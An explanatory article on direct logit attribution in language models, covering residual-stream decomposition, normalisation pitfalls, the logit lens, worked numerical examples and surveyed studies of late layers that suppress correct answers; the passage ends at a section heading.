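# Direct logit attribution for finding the attention heads and MLPs that suppress a correct answer

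## What does it mean for a late layer to suppress a correct answer?

Direct logit attribution measures how much each part of a language model raises or lowers the score of a possible next word. It comes from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations. One use is to study errors in which a model's intermediate layers favour the correct answer but the output is wrong.

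Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, trace one such error in the open language model Qwen-2.5-72B. The task was to compute the determinant of a 4×4 matrix, which involves adding and subtracting a series of products. The model got every product right but wrote a minus sign where it needed a plus. The rest of its arithmetic followed correctly from that error, giving 323 instead of 83. The researchers read the network layer by layer at the position just before the wrong sign and found "+" ahead of "−" through the middle layers. The minus sign took a lasting lead only at 95–99% of the network's depth.

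A mid-network lead for the correct sign is weak evidence, on its own, that the model had worked out the answer, though it may have done so and then lost it. On problems where Qwen wrote the correct sign, that sign also trailed through the middle of the network, and in the median case it moved ahead for good only at 94% depth.

The "correct answer" in these studies is whichever token the experimenter has labelled correct. In an example from *CoRect* (Ma, Zhang and Nie, 2026), a model is asked "How many episodes in season 5 of Curse of Oak Island?" Its intermediate layers strongly favour 111, but it outputs 5. The benchmark counts 111 as correct, though that seems like too many episodes for one season. A late fall in a token's probability is also sometimes what the user wanted. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) follows a word that the prompt forbids the model to use. The word's probability peaks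 around layer 25 of 28 and then drops in runs that obey the instruction, but keeps rising in runs that disobey.

### From the residual stream to a prediction

A language model computes a score for every token that could come next, where a token is a word or fragment of a word from a fixed vocabulary. For example, Llama-2-7B-chat, a fairly small open model that Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) examined in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. It represents each token of the prompt as a vector of 4,096 numbers, and 32 layers update that vector in turn.

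Each layer has two parts. The attention heads bring in information from earlier positions in the text. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes an output and adds it on, and the running total at a token position is the residual stream. For a 32-layer model, then, leaving aside any fixed bias terms,

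h(final) = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a₃₂ + m₃₂

where h₀ is the vector for the token at that position before any layer has run, each a is the summed output of one layer's attention heads, and each m is the output of one layer's MLP.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) set out this additive account. Attention is usually described as stacking the results of all the heads and multiplying the stack by one large matrix. The paper showed that this multiplication splits exactly into one output per head, and that these outputs add up. It analyzed only toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs, but the account also applies to large models because they add their outputs in the same way.

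Whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer adds something that cancels it. If layer 20 has added a vector that favours the right answer, layer 31 can suppress that answer only by adding the opposite vector, or by adding a larger vector that favours some other answer.

To turn the stream into a prediction, the model first rescales the final vector to a standard size, a step called normalisation. It then multiplies the result by the unembedding, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a raw score, called its logit. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities.

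A researcher can also apply these last steps earlier, say to the residual stream after layer 15. This gives a provisional prediction of what the model would output if the remaining layers were missing. The method is called the logit lens, and the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in work on GPT-2, where the intermediate predictions often came close to the final one well before the last layer. At the last layer, the lens must reproduce the model's actual output, and *Semantic Gravity Wells* checks this on every prompt. The lens is an approximation at earlier layers. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) warn in *PatchLens* that it shows what information is present at a layer, which may differ from what the model later uses.

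### Three ways to lose ground

Suppose the logit of the correct token falls by 2 between one layer and the next. Has the answer lost anything? The fall alone is not enough to tell. Softmax computes

p(token) = exp(logit of that token) ÷ sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

and if every logit falls by 2, the top and the bottom of the fraction shrink by the same factor, which cancels. Only differences between logits affect the output. "Pushed down" therefore needs a comparison: down relative to what?

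To illustrate the possibilities, suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, its closest rival has a logit of 9, and 1,000 ordinary tokens have a logit of 2 each. The last column gives the logit difference, which is the correct token's logit minus the rival's.

| What the late layer does | Correct token | Rival | The 1,000 others together | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.7% | 21.6% | 19.7% | +1 |
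| Takes 2 off every logit | 58.7% | 21.6% | 19.7% | +1 |
| Takes 2 off the correct token | 16.1% | 43.9% | 40.0% | −1 |
| Adds 2 to the rival | 24.7% | 67.1% | 8.3% | −1 |
| Adds 2 to each ordinary token | 26.0% | 9.6% | 64.4% | +1 |

Lowering the correct token's logit and raising the rival's both make the rival the top token, and both produce the same logit difference. Raising the logits of the ordinary tokens cuts the correct token's probability by more than half but leaves it far ahead of any other single token, since each ordinary token has well under a tenth of a percent. A model that always outputs its top token would still give the right answer, but one that samples from the probabilities would now be wrong about three times in four.

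Whether a layer lowers the correct token's logit or raises the others depends on the reference point, such as the average logit over the vocabulary. Subtracting 2 from the correct token's logit gives exactly the same probabilities as adding 2 to the logits of all 1,001 other tokens, so no test of the output could distinguish the two.

Real cases are often a mixture. For the prompt "The official currency of Malaysia is called", *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (2024) reports that the right answer "Ringgit" and the wrong answer "Malaysian" both build up in the residual stream until one attention head extracts the wrong one. This looks like suppression by raising a rival answer. *Darkness Visible* (2026) describes a twelve-layer model that ranks "Lincoln" first after "Abraham" from the first layer onward, and whose last MLP slightly reduces the confidence of that prediction. "Lincoln"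 stays the top choice, so the MLP could be spreading probability over many ordinary tokens, but a small cut to "Lincoln" alone would look much the same in the reported figures.

The choice of measure determines which of these events a study can detect. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked models to count letters in words, with prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", and used two measures. The first is a logit difference, the logit of the correct count minus the average logit of the two most likely wrong tokens, which in this task are usually the other two counts among 1, 2 and 3. The subtraction cancels any shift common to all logits, as well as the softmax denominator. Once the final normalisation is fixed, the difference is also a linear function of the residual stream, so it can be split into contributions from separate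 layers. The second measure is the probability of the model's actual output minus the probability of the correct count. It is easier to picture, but it cannot on its own distinguish a fall in the correct answer's probability from a rise in the wrong answer's, because either one widens the gap.

Promotion of one answer can be mistaken for suppression of the other. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), the researchers saw what looked like suppression of the incorrect answer in the late layers and conjectured that the MLPs of layers 28–35 were responsible. The conjecture failed when they measured the two answers separately, because the MLPs with the clearest effects mostly raised the correct answer and no single late MLP had a suppressive effect of the expected size. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) tested from the start whether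 mid-layer attention promotes the negated answer and, separately, whether it suppresses the positive one, and found that promotion was stronger.

For most purposes, the logit difference between the correct answer and a specific rival token is the sensible default measure, because an error means that a particular wrong token got a higher logit than the correct one. A component (one attention head or one MLP) then counts as a suppressor if it lowers this difference, either by lowering the correct answer's logit or by raising the rival's. The individual logits are also worth reporting because they show which of the two happened.

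### Direct, indirect and total effect

A component can change the logits by more than one route. Suppose A is an attention head in a middle layer, B is an MLP in a later layer, and Y is the logit difference at the output. A affects Y directly, because A's output stays in the residual stream all the way to the unembedding. A also affects Y through B, because B's input is the residual stream, which now contains what A added, and B's output in turn affects Y.

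The direct effect of A on Y passes through no later component. The indirect effect passes through B. The total effect, which combines the two, is the change in Y when someone alters A and lets everything downstream respond.

A component's direct and total effects can have opposite signs. Suppose component A directly adds 1 to the logit difference, and a later component B contributes −3 when A's output is in the stream but only −0.5 when it is absent. A then has a direct effect of +1, an indirect effect of −2.5, and a total effect of −1.5. Switching off A would raise the logit difference by 1.5, because 2.5 of the 3 that B subtracts is a response to A. Direct effects alone would suggest that A is helpful and B is the suppressor.

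*Direct logit attribution* (Wendler, 2024) writes the logits, ignoring normalisation, as W·a + W·R(a), where a is the output of a head, W is the unembedding and R(a) is everything that later layers compute. The first term is the direct effect and the second is the indirect effect. However, later layers would add something to the stream even if the head were silent, so the head's indirect effect, in the causal sense, is only the part of W·R(a) that changes when a changes. In the example above, that is the difference between −3 and −0.5. Direct logit attribution measures only the first term. It therefore takes little compute, since one ordinary run of the model supplies the direct effects of all components at once, but its results are provisional until someone intervenes on the model.

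The two standard interventions are ablation and activation patching. Ablation replaces a component's output with something uninformative, such as zero or its average over many prompts, and measures how the logits change. Activation patching copies an internal vector from one run of the model into another. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". If copying a vector from the first run into the second shifts the completion towards "Paris", that vector was enough to carry the difference between the two cities. Both methods ordinarily measure total effects, because the later layers run again on the altered stream.

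### Why the location matters

Knowing which component suppresses the correct answer helps a researcher choose a fix. If a few attention heads are responsible, the researcher can try switching them off. *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) studies models whose prompts contain worked examples with false labels, which lower accuracy in the late layers. In GPT-J, one of the models most affected, zeroing only the late attention heads helped about as much as removing the late layers entirely, while zeroing only the MLPs helped much less.

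Switching off an entire MLP that suppresses the correct answer also affects the many other predictions it contributes to. Ma and colleagues make a narrower change. They find the layers whose MLP output lowers the logit of the token they want to protect, and cancel only the part of that output that points against the token.

If many components share the responsibility, there may be no single one worth removing, and the remaining option is to change the residual stream directly. Agarwal and colleagues did this for their sign errors by subtracting one direction that separates "−" from "+". On held-out calculus problems, this reversed 13 of 14 errors in which Llama-3.3-70B had wrongly written a minus. The same procedure changed almost nothing on Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model in which the sign emerges just as late. In Phi-4, about 15 layers each add to the same sign, which typically leads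 the alternative by 17.8 logits.

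## How is a layer's update divided among heads and the MLP and converted into logits?

To find which component lowers the correct answer, a researcher splits a layer's update exactly into one vector per attention head plus one for the MLP, then converts each vector into the amount it adds to the final logit difference. The conversion depends on a convention about the final normalisation, and that convention can mislead even in the last layer, where there are no later components for the update to affect.

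### Splitting the update

Take the position at which the model is about to write its answer, and let x be the residual stream there as it enters a layer. In most current models the heads run first and the MLP reads the result, so the stream goes through two more states:

x_mid = x + o₁ + o₂ + … + o_H + b

x_out = x_mid + m

The vectors o₁ to o_H are the outputs of the layer's H heads, b is a fixed bias, and m is the MLP's output. The MLP computes m from x_mid, not from x, so it can respond to what the heads in the same layer added.

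Each head works in a few steps. It gives every position up to the current one an attention weight, and the weights sum to one. It uses them to average the value vectors at those positions, which are short summaries of the residual stream there, often 64 or 128 numbers long. This average, r, is too short to add to the stream, so the layer's output matrix expands it to full width. To get a separate output for each head, Elhage and colleagues cut this matrix into blocks of columns, one block per head, which gives

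oᵢ = Wᵢ rᵢ

for head i and its block Wᵢ. In Llama-2-7B-chat, for example, a layer has 32 heads, and each head has 128 of the matrix's 4,096 columns.

The attention output bias b belongs to no head. The TransformerLens library's documentation, *transformer_lens.ActivationCache*, gives the attention output as the sum of the head results plus this bias. Sharing b equally among the heads would shift all their scores for no good reason, so it is better to give it its own row. The MLP's output bias usually stays with the MLP. Both biases add the same vector on every prompt, so neither can by itself explain why a model fails on one prompt and succeeds on a similar one. Many recent models, including the Llama family, have no such biases.

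### Converting a vector into logits

The final normalisation takes the last residual stream, x_final, and produces

γ ⊙ (x_final − μ) / σ + β

Here μ is the average of the stream's entries, and σ, the scale, is their standard deviation. The gain γ and the offset β are learned vectors, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. This formula is LayerNorm, but most recent open models use RMSNorm, which drops μ and β and sets σ to the root mean square of the entries.

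Let w_c and w_r be the rows of the unembedding for the correct token and its rival. The logit difference is then

L = (d · x_final) / σ + k

where d = γ ⊙ (w_c − w_r) and k = β · (w_c − w_r). With LayerNorm one also subtracts from d its own average entry, which has the same effect as subtracting μ from the stream. The constant k is the same on every prompt, and under RMSNorm it is zero.

It is easy to leave out the gain, and doing so can reverse the sign of a component's contribution. Suppose the stream has only two entries, w_c − w_r is (1, −1), and a head adds (2, 1). Without the gain, the head's projection is 2 − 1 = +1, so the head seems to help the correct answer. With a gain of (0.5, 1.5), the projection is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the head hurts the correct answer.

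The dot product of d with a sum is the sum of the dot products. For the last layer, therefore,

L = (d·x)/σ + (d·o₁)/σ + … + (d·o_H)/σ + (d·b)/σ + (d·m)/σ + k

Head i's direct logit attribution is (d·oᵢ)/σ, and the MLP's is (d·m)/σ. For an earlier layer, the formula has an extra term for each later component, but σ is still the scale of the final residual stream.

The sum is exact apart from rounding, so checking it against the model's logit immediately reveals a forgotten gain or bias. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, added up the contributions of all heads and MLPs in three models of 3–4 billion parameters. On each prompt, the total came within 0.05 of the model's logit for the answer. They also found that no head directly contributed more than 0.2, so scores in real models can be much smaller than those in the example below.

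Direct logit attribution conventionally divides every component's output by the same normalisation scale, σ. The model computes σ from the whole stream, so every component has some influence on it, but the formula treats it as fixed. Normalising each component separately would rescale every output to the same size, and the results would no longer sum to the logit. TransformerLens therefore stores σ from the original run and divides every output by it. Sharing σ doesn't affect the ranking of components within one prediction, but σ changes between predictions, and *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) points out that magnitudes change with it.

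### A worked example

In this example, a model has RMSNorm, no biases and four heads per layer. Before the last layer, the stream has a projection of 20 onto d and a scale of 8. After the layer, its scale is 10.

| Term | Projection onto d | Divided by the final scale of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Stream before the layer | +20 | +2.0 |
| Head 1 | +3 | +0.3 |
| Head 2 | −2 | −0.2 |
| Head 3 | −16 | −1.6 |
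| Head 4 | −1 | −0.1 |
| MLP | −11 | −1.1 |
| Final stream | −7 | −0.7 |

The model gives the rival about twice the probability of the correct answer, since exp(0.7) is about 2. Head 3 and the MLP account for nearly all of the reduction in the correct answer's logit relative to the rival's. Removing only head 3's −1.6 would leave a difference of +0.9, and removing only the MLP's −1.1 would leave +0.4, so either change would put the correct answer back ahead of the rival if the other contributions stayed the same. But removing head 3 might well change the MLP's contribution, because the MLP reads head 3's output.

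The logit lens gives a different figure for the same layer. Before the layer it divides 20 by the scale at that point, 8, and reads +2.5. After the layer it reads −0.7. The lens has fallen by 3.2, but the heads and MLP add up to only −2.7. The missing 0.5 comes from rescaling: the 20 that was already in the stream was worth 2.5 under the old scale and is worth 2.0 under the new one. In general,

change in lens = (d · update)/σ_after + (d · x) × (1/σ_after − 1/σ_before)

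and DLA splits up only the first term.

Dividing the update by the old scale is equally legitimate. The components would then add up to −27/8, or about −3.4, and the rescaling term would be about +0.2. The total is still −3.2, and each component's share of the update is unchanged. The usual choice, the final scale, has the practical advantage that contributions from all layers add up to the model's actual output.

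The choice of scale matters more for earlier layers. Suppose that at layer 15 of a 32-layer model the scale is 4, and the layer lowers the projection from 12 to 4 without changing the scale. The lens's logit difference falls from +3.0 to +1.0. DLA divides the same update of −8 by the final scale of 10 and gives −0.8. The residual stream tends to grow with depth, so a large mid-network drop in the lens can correspond to small DLA scores. The lens measures how the provisional prediction changed at that depth, while DLA measures how much of the final logit difference the layer's output directly accounts for.

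With RMSNorm, rescaling alone cannot turn a correct answer into a wrong one, because dividing by a different positive number can shrink a lead but never reverse it. So when the lead measured by the lens changes sign within a layer, some component must have added something that favours the rival. LayerNorm's constant k allows exceptions when the lead is small.

Because of rescaling, however, DLA can score a layer as suppressing an answer whose logit the layer left unchanged. Suppose the last layer had added −0.2x, shortening the stream by a fifth. The projection would fall from 20 to 16 and the scale from 8 to 6.4, so the lens would give +2.5 both before and after. DLA would still give the layer −4/6.4, or about −0.6. The equal and opposite gain would be in the rescaling term, which an analysis of components alone leaves out. *Simulated Adoption* (2026) derives a general version. To a first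 approximation, an update changes a logit by an alignment term minus a norm correction, which grows with the part of the update that lies along the existing stream. DLA includes only the alignment term, even though the two terms cancel exactly when the update only stretches or shrinks the stream.

### How large is the error from freezing the scale?

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured how much direct logit attribution (DLA) scores differ from attention heads' direct effects in GPT-2 small. To find a head's direct effect, they subtracted its output from the final residual stream, recomputed the LayerNorm so that its scale could change, and recorded the change in the correct next token's logit. Over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the average gap between the DLA score and the direct effect was 49% of the average size of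 the direct effect, with a 95% interval of 30–66%.

They also removed the source of the gap by replacing the changing scale in each LayerNorm with a fixed number, one LayerNorm at a time, while fine-tuning GPT-2 models on ordinary text. This did little harm to the models' quality. For GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the prediction loss rose by about 0.03. In the resulting version of GPT-2 small, DLA matched the direct effect exactly, as it must when the scale is constant. A control model fine-tuned for the same number of steps with its LayerNorms in place had a gap of 58%, so fine-tuning itself did not cause the improvement.

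The altered models are useful for studying the method but are imperfect substitutes for the originals. Baroni and colleagues note that the altered models have similar but not identical internals and are noticeably overconfident. The work covers models only up to GPT-2 XL, and the conference version has a more modest title, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*.

DLA's error of about half was measured on the raw logit of a single token, and a logit difference should usually have a smaller error. In the worked example, suppose that removing head 3 lowers the scale from 10 to 9. The remaining projection is −7 + 16 = 9, so the logit difference becomes +1.0. Head 3's direct effect is therefore −1.7, close to its DLA score of −1.6.

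The same calculation can be done for the correct token's raw logit. If the token's projection is 150, its logit is 15, and if head 3 contributed −10 of that projection, the head's DLA score is −1.0. Without the head, the logit would be 160/9, or about 17.8, so the direct effect is −2.8. The scale changes by the same amount in both cases, but the effect of that change grows with the projection left after the head is removed. That projection can be large for a raw logit and small for the difference between two close rivals, so the 49% figure probably overstates the error for the logit difference, the measure that matters here.

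A researcher who suspects a particular head can calculate its direct effect with the scale recomputed, which takes a subtraction, a normalisation and a dot product but no further run of the model. Recomputed effects don't add up to the total, because each uses a different scale. So it makes sense to survey all the components with DLA and then use the recomputed effect to check the few that stand out.

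A linear approximation that includes the norm correction is another option. *AtP* (2024) compared this approximation with freezing the scale, for experiments that replace one activation vector with another. Freezing did better when the new vector had the same length as the old one or, with rare exceptions, pointed in a very different direction. It mostly did worse when the two vectors were close. Removing one head out of hundreds usually changes the final stream only slightly, which suggests that the correction is worth including.

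Some components act almost entirely through the scale. The companion post to *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* describes "entropy neurons", which write into directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero, so their DLA scores are close to zero for every token. But they lengthen the stream, which raises σ, shrinks all the logit differences together and makes the model less confident. In the worked example, their effect would appear in the 0.5 from rescaling. Baroni and colleagues identified three of these neurons in GPT-2 medium. Replacing their activations with averages raised the prediction loss in the original model but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm. Ablating an ordinary component also changes the scale, because normalisation amplifies whatever remains when the stream is shorter. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware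 Backpropagation* (2025) counts this as a form of self-repair.

### Which number should the components explain?

The derivation used the logit difference, but the same steps work for any target that is a linear function of the logits. The choice of target can change the sign of a component's attribution. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and one head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of "Canberra", adds 1.2 to "Sydney", and subtracts 0.3 from "Melbourne". It adds 0.8 on average across the vocabulary.

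| Target | The head's score |
|---|---|
| Logit of "Canberra" | +0.5 |
| Centred logit ("Canberra" minus the vocabulary average) | −0.3 |
| Logit difference, "Canberra" minus "Sydney" | −0.7 |
| Logit difference, "Canberra" minus "Melbourne" | +0.8 |

If the model's wrong answer was "Sydney", this head is a suppressor, even though it looks helpful when judged only by the raw logit of "Canberra". If the wrong answer was "Melbourne", the head is helping. The rival should therefore be the token that the model preferred. TransformerLens calls choosing the tokens "both important and difficult" and recommends also looking at a component's effect on the whole vocabulary, which in this example would quickly show that the head promotes "Sydney".

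The raw logit also includes any shift common to all tokens, which centring removes. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) subtract the vocabulary's average unembedding vector from the target token's so that the score reflects how much a component raises that token's probability. It does so only roughly, because the gradient of the log probability uses an average weighted by each token's probability, while a plain average gives "Sydney" the same weight as a punctuation mark. When the correct token and one rival have nearly all the probability, the weighted version reduces to the logit difference multiplied by one minus the correct token's probability. The centred logit is still useful when there is no obvious rival, for instance when a model's errors are spread over many tokens.

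Probability is the most natural target but the hardest to divide up, because each component's contribution depends on the order in which the components are added. In the worked example, if only the two tokens matter, the +2.0 from the earlier stream gives the correct answer a probability of 88%. Adding the heads' −1.6 lowers it to 60%, and then adding the MLP's −1.1 lowers it to 33%, so the heads account for 28 percentage points of the drop and the MLP for 27. If the MLP is added first, it lowers the probability from 88% to 71%, a drop of 17 points, and the heads account for the remaining 38. The logit contributions are the same in either order.

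Layers have a natural order, and *IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) uses it to divide a probability exactly among them. It integrates the slope of the probability along a path through the successive residual streams. Since the integral of a slope is the change between the endpoints, each layer's score equals the change in the logit-lens probability across that layer. The scores so defined add up to the total change, with the normalisation and the softmax included. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's answer "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi", the token "capital" has almost all of its probability by layer 12, loses 8 percentage points at layer 14 and regains them at layer 15.

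Nguyen's method is a good way to find such dips, but it does not show which head or MLP caused one, and it leaves out anything a layer contributes through later layers. The scores also depend on which layers the researcher includes, because each layer's score includes all the changes since the previous layer on the list. The logit difference is still the better target for measuring how much each head or MLP within a layer contributed.

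### Splitting heads and MLPs further

A head's output is a weighted sum over earlier positions, so its contribution divides again. The share that comes through position t is

αₜ × (d · Wᵢ vₜ) / σ

where αₜ is the attention weight on that position and vₜ is its value vector. Suppose that head 3 in the worked example put attention weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on three tokens, and that the value vectors, once converted to logit differences, were worth −2.5, +1.0 and −0.5. The tokens would then contribute −1.75, +0.2 and −0.05, which add up to the head's −1.6. The attention weights alone would not have revealed that the second token was helping.

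Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) used this split in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* to study models that obey a user's instruction when it conflicts with the operator's, such as "answer in French" against "answer in English". For each head, they summed the contributions from each instruction's tokens to the logit of the reply's first word. Where the user's instruction contributed more, they scaled its value vectors down and the operator's up. On one set of conflicting prompts, this raised the rate at which Llama-3.1-70B followed the operator from 4.9% to 92.0%. Their formula ignores normalisation, which matters little when comparing two parts of the same head's output, since both have the same divisor.

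These shares don't directly measure the influence of words, because by the middle of the network, the residual stream at a word's position also holds information from earlier words. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, therefore estimated how much of each input word was present at each position and divided the credit accordingly. For example, if a word makes up half of a position that adds 10 to a logit and a quarter of another that adds 4, the word gets 5 + 1 = 6.

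They tested the method on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical continuations, using the logit difference between the two. After "A report about the Impressionists", GPT-2 small's logit for "has" is 3.1 higher than its logit for "have", and the method correctly attributes this to "report" rather than the nearer, plural noun. Across several kinds of grammar, the method identified the word that determines the correct continuation more often than methods based on gradients or on deleting words. Tracking the mixture of words helped most when that word was far from the prediction. The estimate of this mixture is an extra approximation, but the exact sum over positions does not depend on it.

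An MLP divides by neuron. Its output is

m = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + bias

where aⱼ is the activation of neuron j on this prompt and uⱼ is a fixed vector that the neuron always writes along. The neuron's contribution is aⱼ (d · uⱼ)/σ. The fixed vector determines which tokens the neuron can affect, and the activation determines how strongly and with what sign. In the gated MLPs of most recent models, activations can be strongly negative, so the same neuron can suppress an answer on one prompt and promote it on another.

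According to TransformerLens, storing every neuron's output takes a great deal of memory. When the two tokens are fixed, one can instead compute d · uⱼ, a single number, once for each neuron and multiply it by that neuron's activation on each prompt.

The neuron scores add up exactly to the MLP's score. However, a neuron's activation is a nonlinear function of the residual stream, so it can't be divided as exactly among the heads and MLPs that fed it. Chen and colleagues continue the division backward by holding attention weights and activations at their values from the original run and dividing each activation's credit in proportion to its inputs, which adds another convention at every step.

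### Models with a different layout

In models with a parallel layout, such as GPT-J, the heads and the MLP read the same stream x and the layer adds both results at the end, so there is no x_mid. The update is still a sum and the DLA formula is the same, but the interpretation is a little simpler because the MLP cannot respond to heads in its own layer, though MLPs in later layers still can. In the usual layout, some of the MLP's −1.1 in the worked example might be a response to head 3's output.

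Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, departs further from the standard design. According to its technical report, *Gemma 2* (2024), it applies RMSNorm to the output of each sublayer as well as to the input. The vector that enters the residual stream is therefore

γ′ ⊙ (o₁ + … + o_H) / ρ

where ρ is the scale of the combined head output and γ′ is another learned gain. The attention sublayer as a whole and the MLP as a whole still have scores that add up to the logit difference as before. Dividing the attention score among the heads now requires freezing ρ too, and dividing the MLP's score among neurons needs the same step. A researcher who takes the heads' outputs before this normalisation will get the wrong sizes, and, since γ′ weights the entries unequally, possibly the wrong signs.

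Gemma 2 also caps its final logits by replacing each raw logit z with 30 × tanh(z/30), which keeps the result between −30 and 30. The cap preserves the order of the logits, so a component that lowers the raw difference between two tokens, with everything else fixed, still pushes towards the rival. But the cap changes the sizes of the logits and the differences between them. For example, raw logits of 42 and 40 become about 26.6 and 26.1, so a lead of 2 shrinks to less than 0.5.

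Values this large are normal for the model. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) measured the raw logits of the two answer tokens at the midpoint between pairs of final residual streams. The median size of these logits was 42, or 1.4 times the cap constant, and at that size the cap passes on only about a fifth of a small change. They used a linear approximation to predict how far a change along one direction of the final stream could move the output. It was off by a median of 2–6% in models without a cap and 28% in Gemma 2. When they removed the cap but kept the weights and internal states the same, the approximation became as accurate as in the other large models on three of five measures, and most of the accuracy gap closed on the other two.

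DLA is linear, so it cannot exactly divide a capped logit. For Gemma 2, a researcher can keep the component scores in raw logits, where they add up, and apply the cap only to the two totals.

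## Was the correct answer there before the late layers?

Direct logit attribution finds apparent suppressors in every error, even when the model never had the correct answer. When the model outputs a wrong token, the final logit difference between the correct token and the wrong one is negative, so at least one of the terms that add up to it must be negative. Suppose a model has never learned the capital of Burkina Faso, and a late MLP that favours well-known cities makes it answer "Lagos". The MLP lowers the logit of "Ouagadougou" relative to "Lagos", so it counts as a suppressor even though it had no correct answer to suppress.

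The logit lens can partly rule this out, and so can a probe, a small classifier trained here to predict the correct answer from the residual stream. Together they distinguish four cases that all end in the same wrong output.

| Case | Logit lens | Probe | What there is to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer led and lost | The correct token leads at an intermediate layer, then falls behind | Usually succeeds | The component that reversed the lead |
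| The answer was decodable but never high in the logits | The correct token never gets near the top | Succeeds | Perhaps nothing, since no component need have lowered it |
| An earlier layer erased the answer | The correct token falls behind well before the late layers | Succeeds, then fails | A component further upstream |
| The model never computed the answer | The correct token never gets near the top | Does no better than guessing | Nothing |

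### Answers that led and lost

The best evidence that a correct answer can rank first and then be lost comes from questions whose answer is in the prompt. Ma and colleagues sampled 500 cases from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. In each case, a passage supplied with the question conflicted with what the model had learned in training. They used the logit lens to track the correct token's rank through the layers. In 282 cases (56%), the token ranked first at some layer but was not the final output. In 154 of these, it ranked first in the intermediate layers but dropped later, and in the other 128 it stayed first until the last layer. Those 128 are the most convenient for attribution because the search can start with the heads and MLP of a single layer.

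*MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (2026) describes a similar pattern in models that take both images and text. When the image and text conflict, the intermediate layers often favour the answer that matches the image, and the later layers then switch to the one that matches the text.

The count of 282 covers only errors. Ma and colleagues accept that some changes of rank may be legitimate steps in the model's reasoning, and they give no figure for how often a token that leads early is overtaken on questions the model gets right. The count also doesn't help with the other 218 errors, in which the correct token never led.

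### Answers that never came near the top

Lost leads seem to be much rarer when the model has to answer from memory. In *MechLens*, Gao (2026) used the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and looked for the first layer at which the correct answer entered the logit lens's top ten. The share of correct answers that never did so at any intermediate layer ranged from 26.8% in Mistral-7B to 93.4% in Pythia-6.9B. It was 85.9% in Qwen2.5-7B, where none of the 817 correct answers ranked first before the last layer, so by Ma and colleagues' criterion that model would have had no mid-network leads to lose.

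Gao's measure groups answers that first appear at the last layer with answers that never appear, so it doesn't establish Gao's conclusion that facts "crystallize" abruptly at the end of the network. Many of these answers probably never appear, since Qwen picked the true answer from a list only 22% of the time. In one of Gao's controls, Pythia-6.9B and Gemma-7B can't classify the sentiment of a sentence without worked examples, yet the measure counts 100% of their correct answers on that task as late.

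The measure also follows only the first token of the answer, and TruthfulQA's reference answers are mostly full sentences. When the question is what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, one reference answer begins "The watermelon seeds", so the measure would track the rank of "The". A model that was about to answer "Nothing" would count as lacking the answer. Gao checked later tokens on 100 questions and found similar depths, but for those tokens the prompt already contains the start of the correct answer.

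When Gao multiplied the output of Qwen's final normalisation by 1.5, the share of late answers rose from 85.9% to 95.7%. But rescaling never changes the order of the logits, so it cannot move a token into or out of the top ten. Either the intervention did something else as well or the ranks contain an error. For the same reason, Gao's finding that removing the normalisation left the ranks unchanged is little evidence for the claim that the lateness is a property of the residual stream.

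### How much of the disagreement is due to the task?

The difference in task probably explains most of the difference in results. On the sentiment task, only 0.5% of Qwen's correct answers were late, compared with 84.9% of its factual answers in a sample of the same size. The model and the measure were the same, so changing the task alone can produce a gap this large. As with Ma and colleagues' questions, the sentiment prompts contain the evidence, so the model can find the answer in the prompt and does not have to recall it.

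The choice of cases adds to the gap. Ma and colleagues looked only at errors in which two sources of information disagreed, while Gao included every question, whether or not the model had any information about the answer. Training also matters. In a pilot with the instruction-tuned version of Qwen, Gao's figure fell from 85.9% to 37.3%. The difference in thresholds narrows the gap, since it is easier to enter the top ten than to rank first. No study has varied these factors one at a time, so exactly how much each contributes is unknown.

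In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) study an intermediate case, short factual answers that the model must recall from memory. They gave eight models 500 PopQA questions each. For each question a model got wrong, they compared the first token of the correct answer with the first tokens of up to eight decoys, which were answers to other questions of the same type, such as other people's birthplaces. They counted the correct token as readable if its best score between 40% and 90% of the network's depth beat the best score of every decoy. Depending on the model, 23% to 42% of failures met this test, compared with about 11% expected from guessing among nine candidates. So models sometimes carry a recalled answer that they fail to output, though beating eight decoys is far easier than ranking first in the whole vocabulary.

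### What the tuned lens corrects

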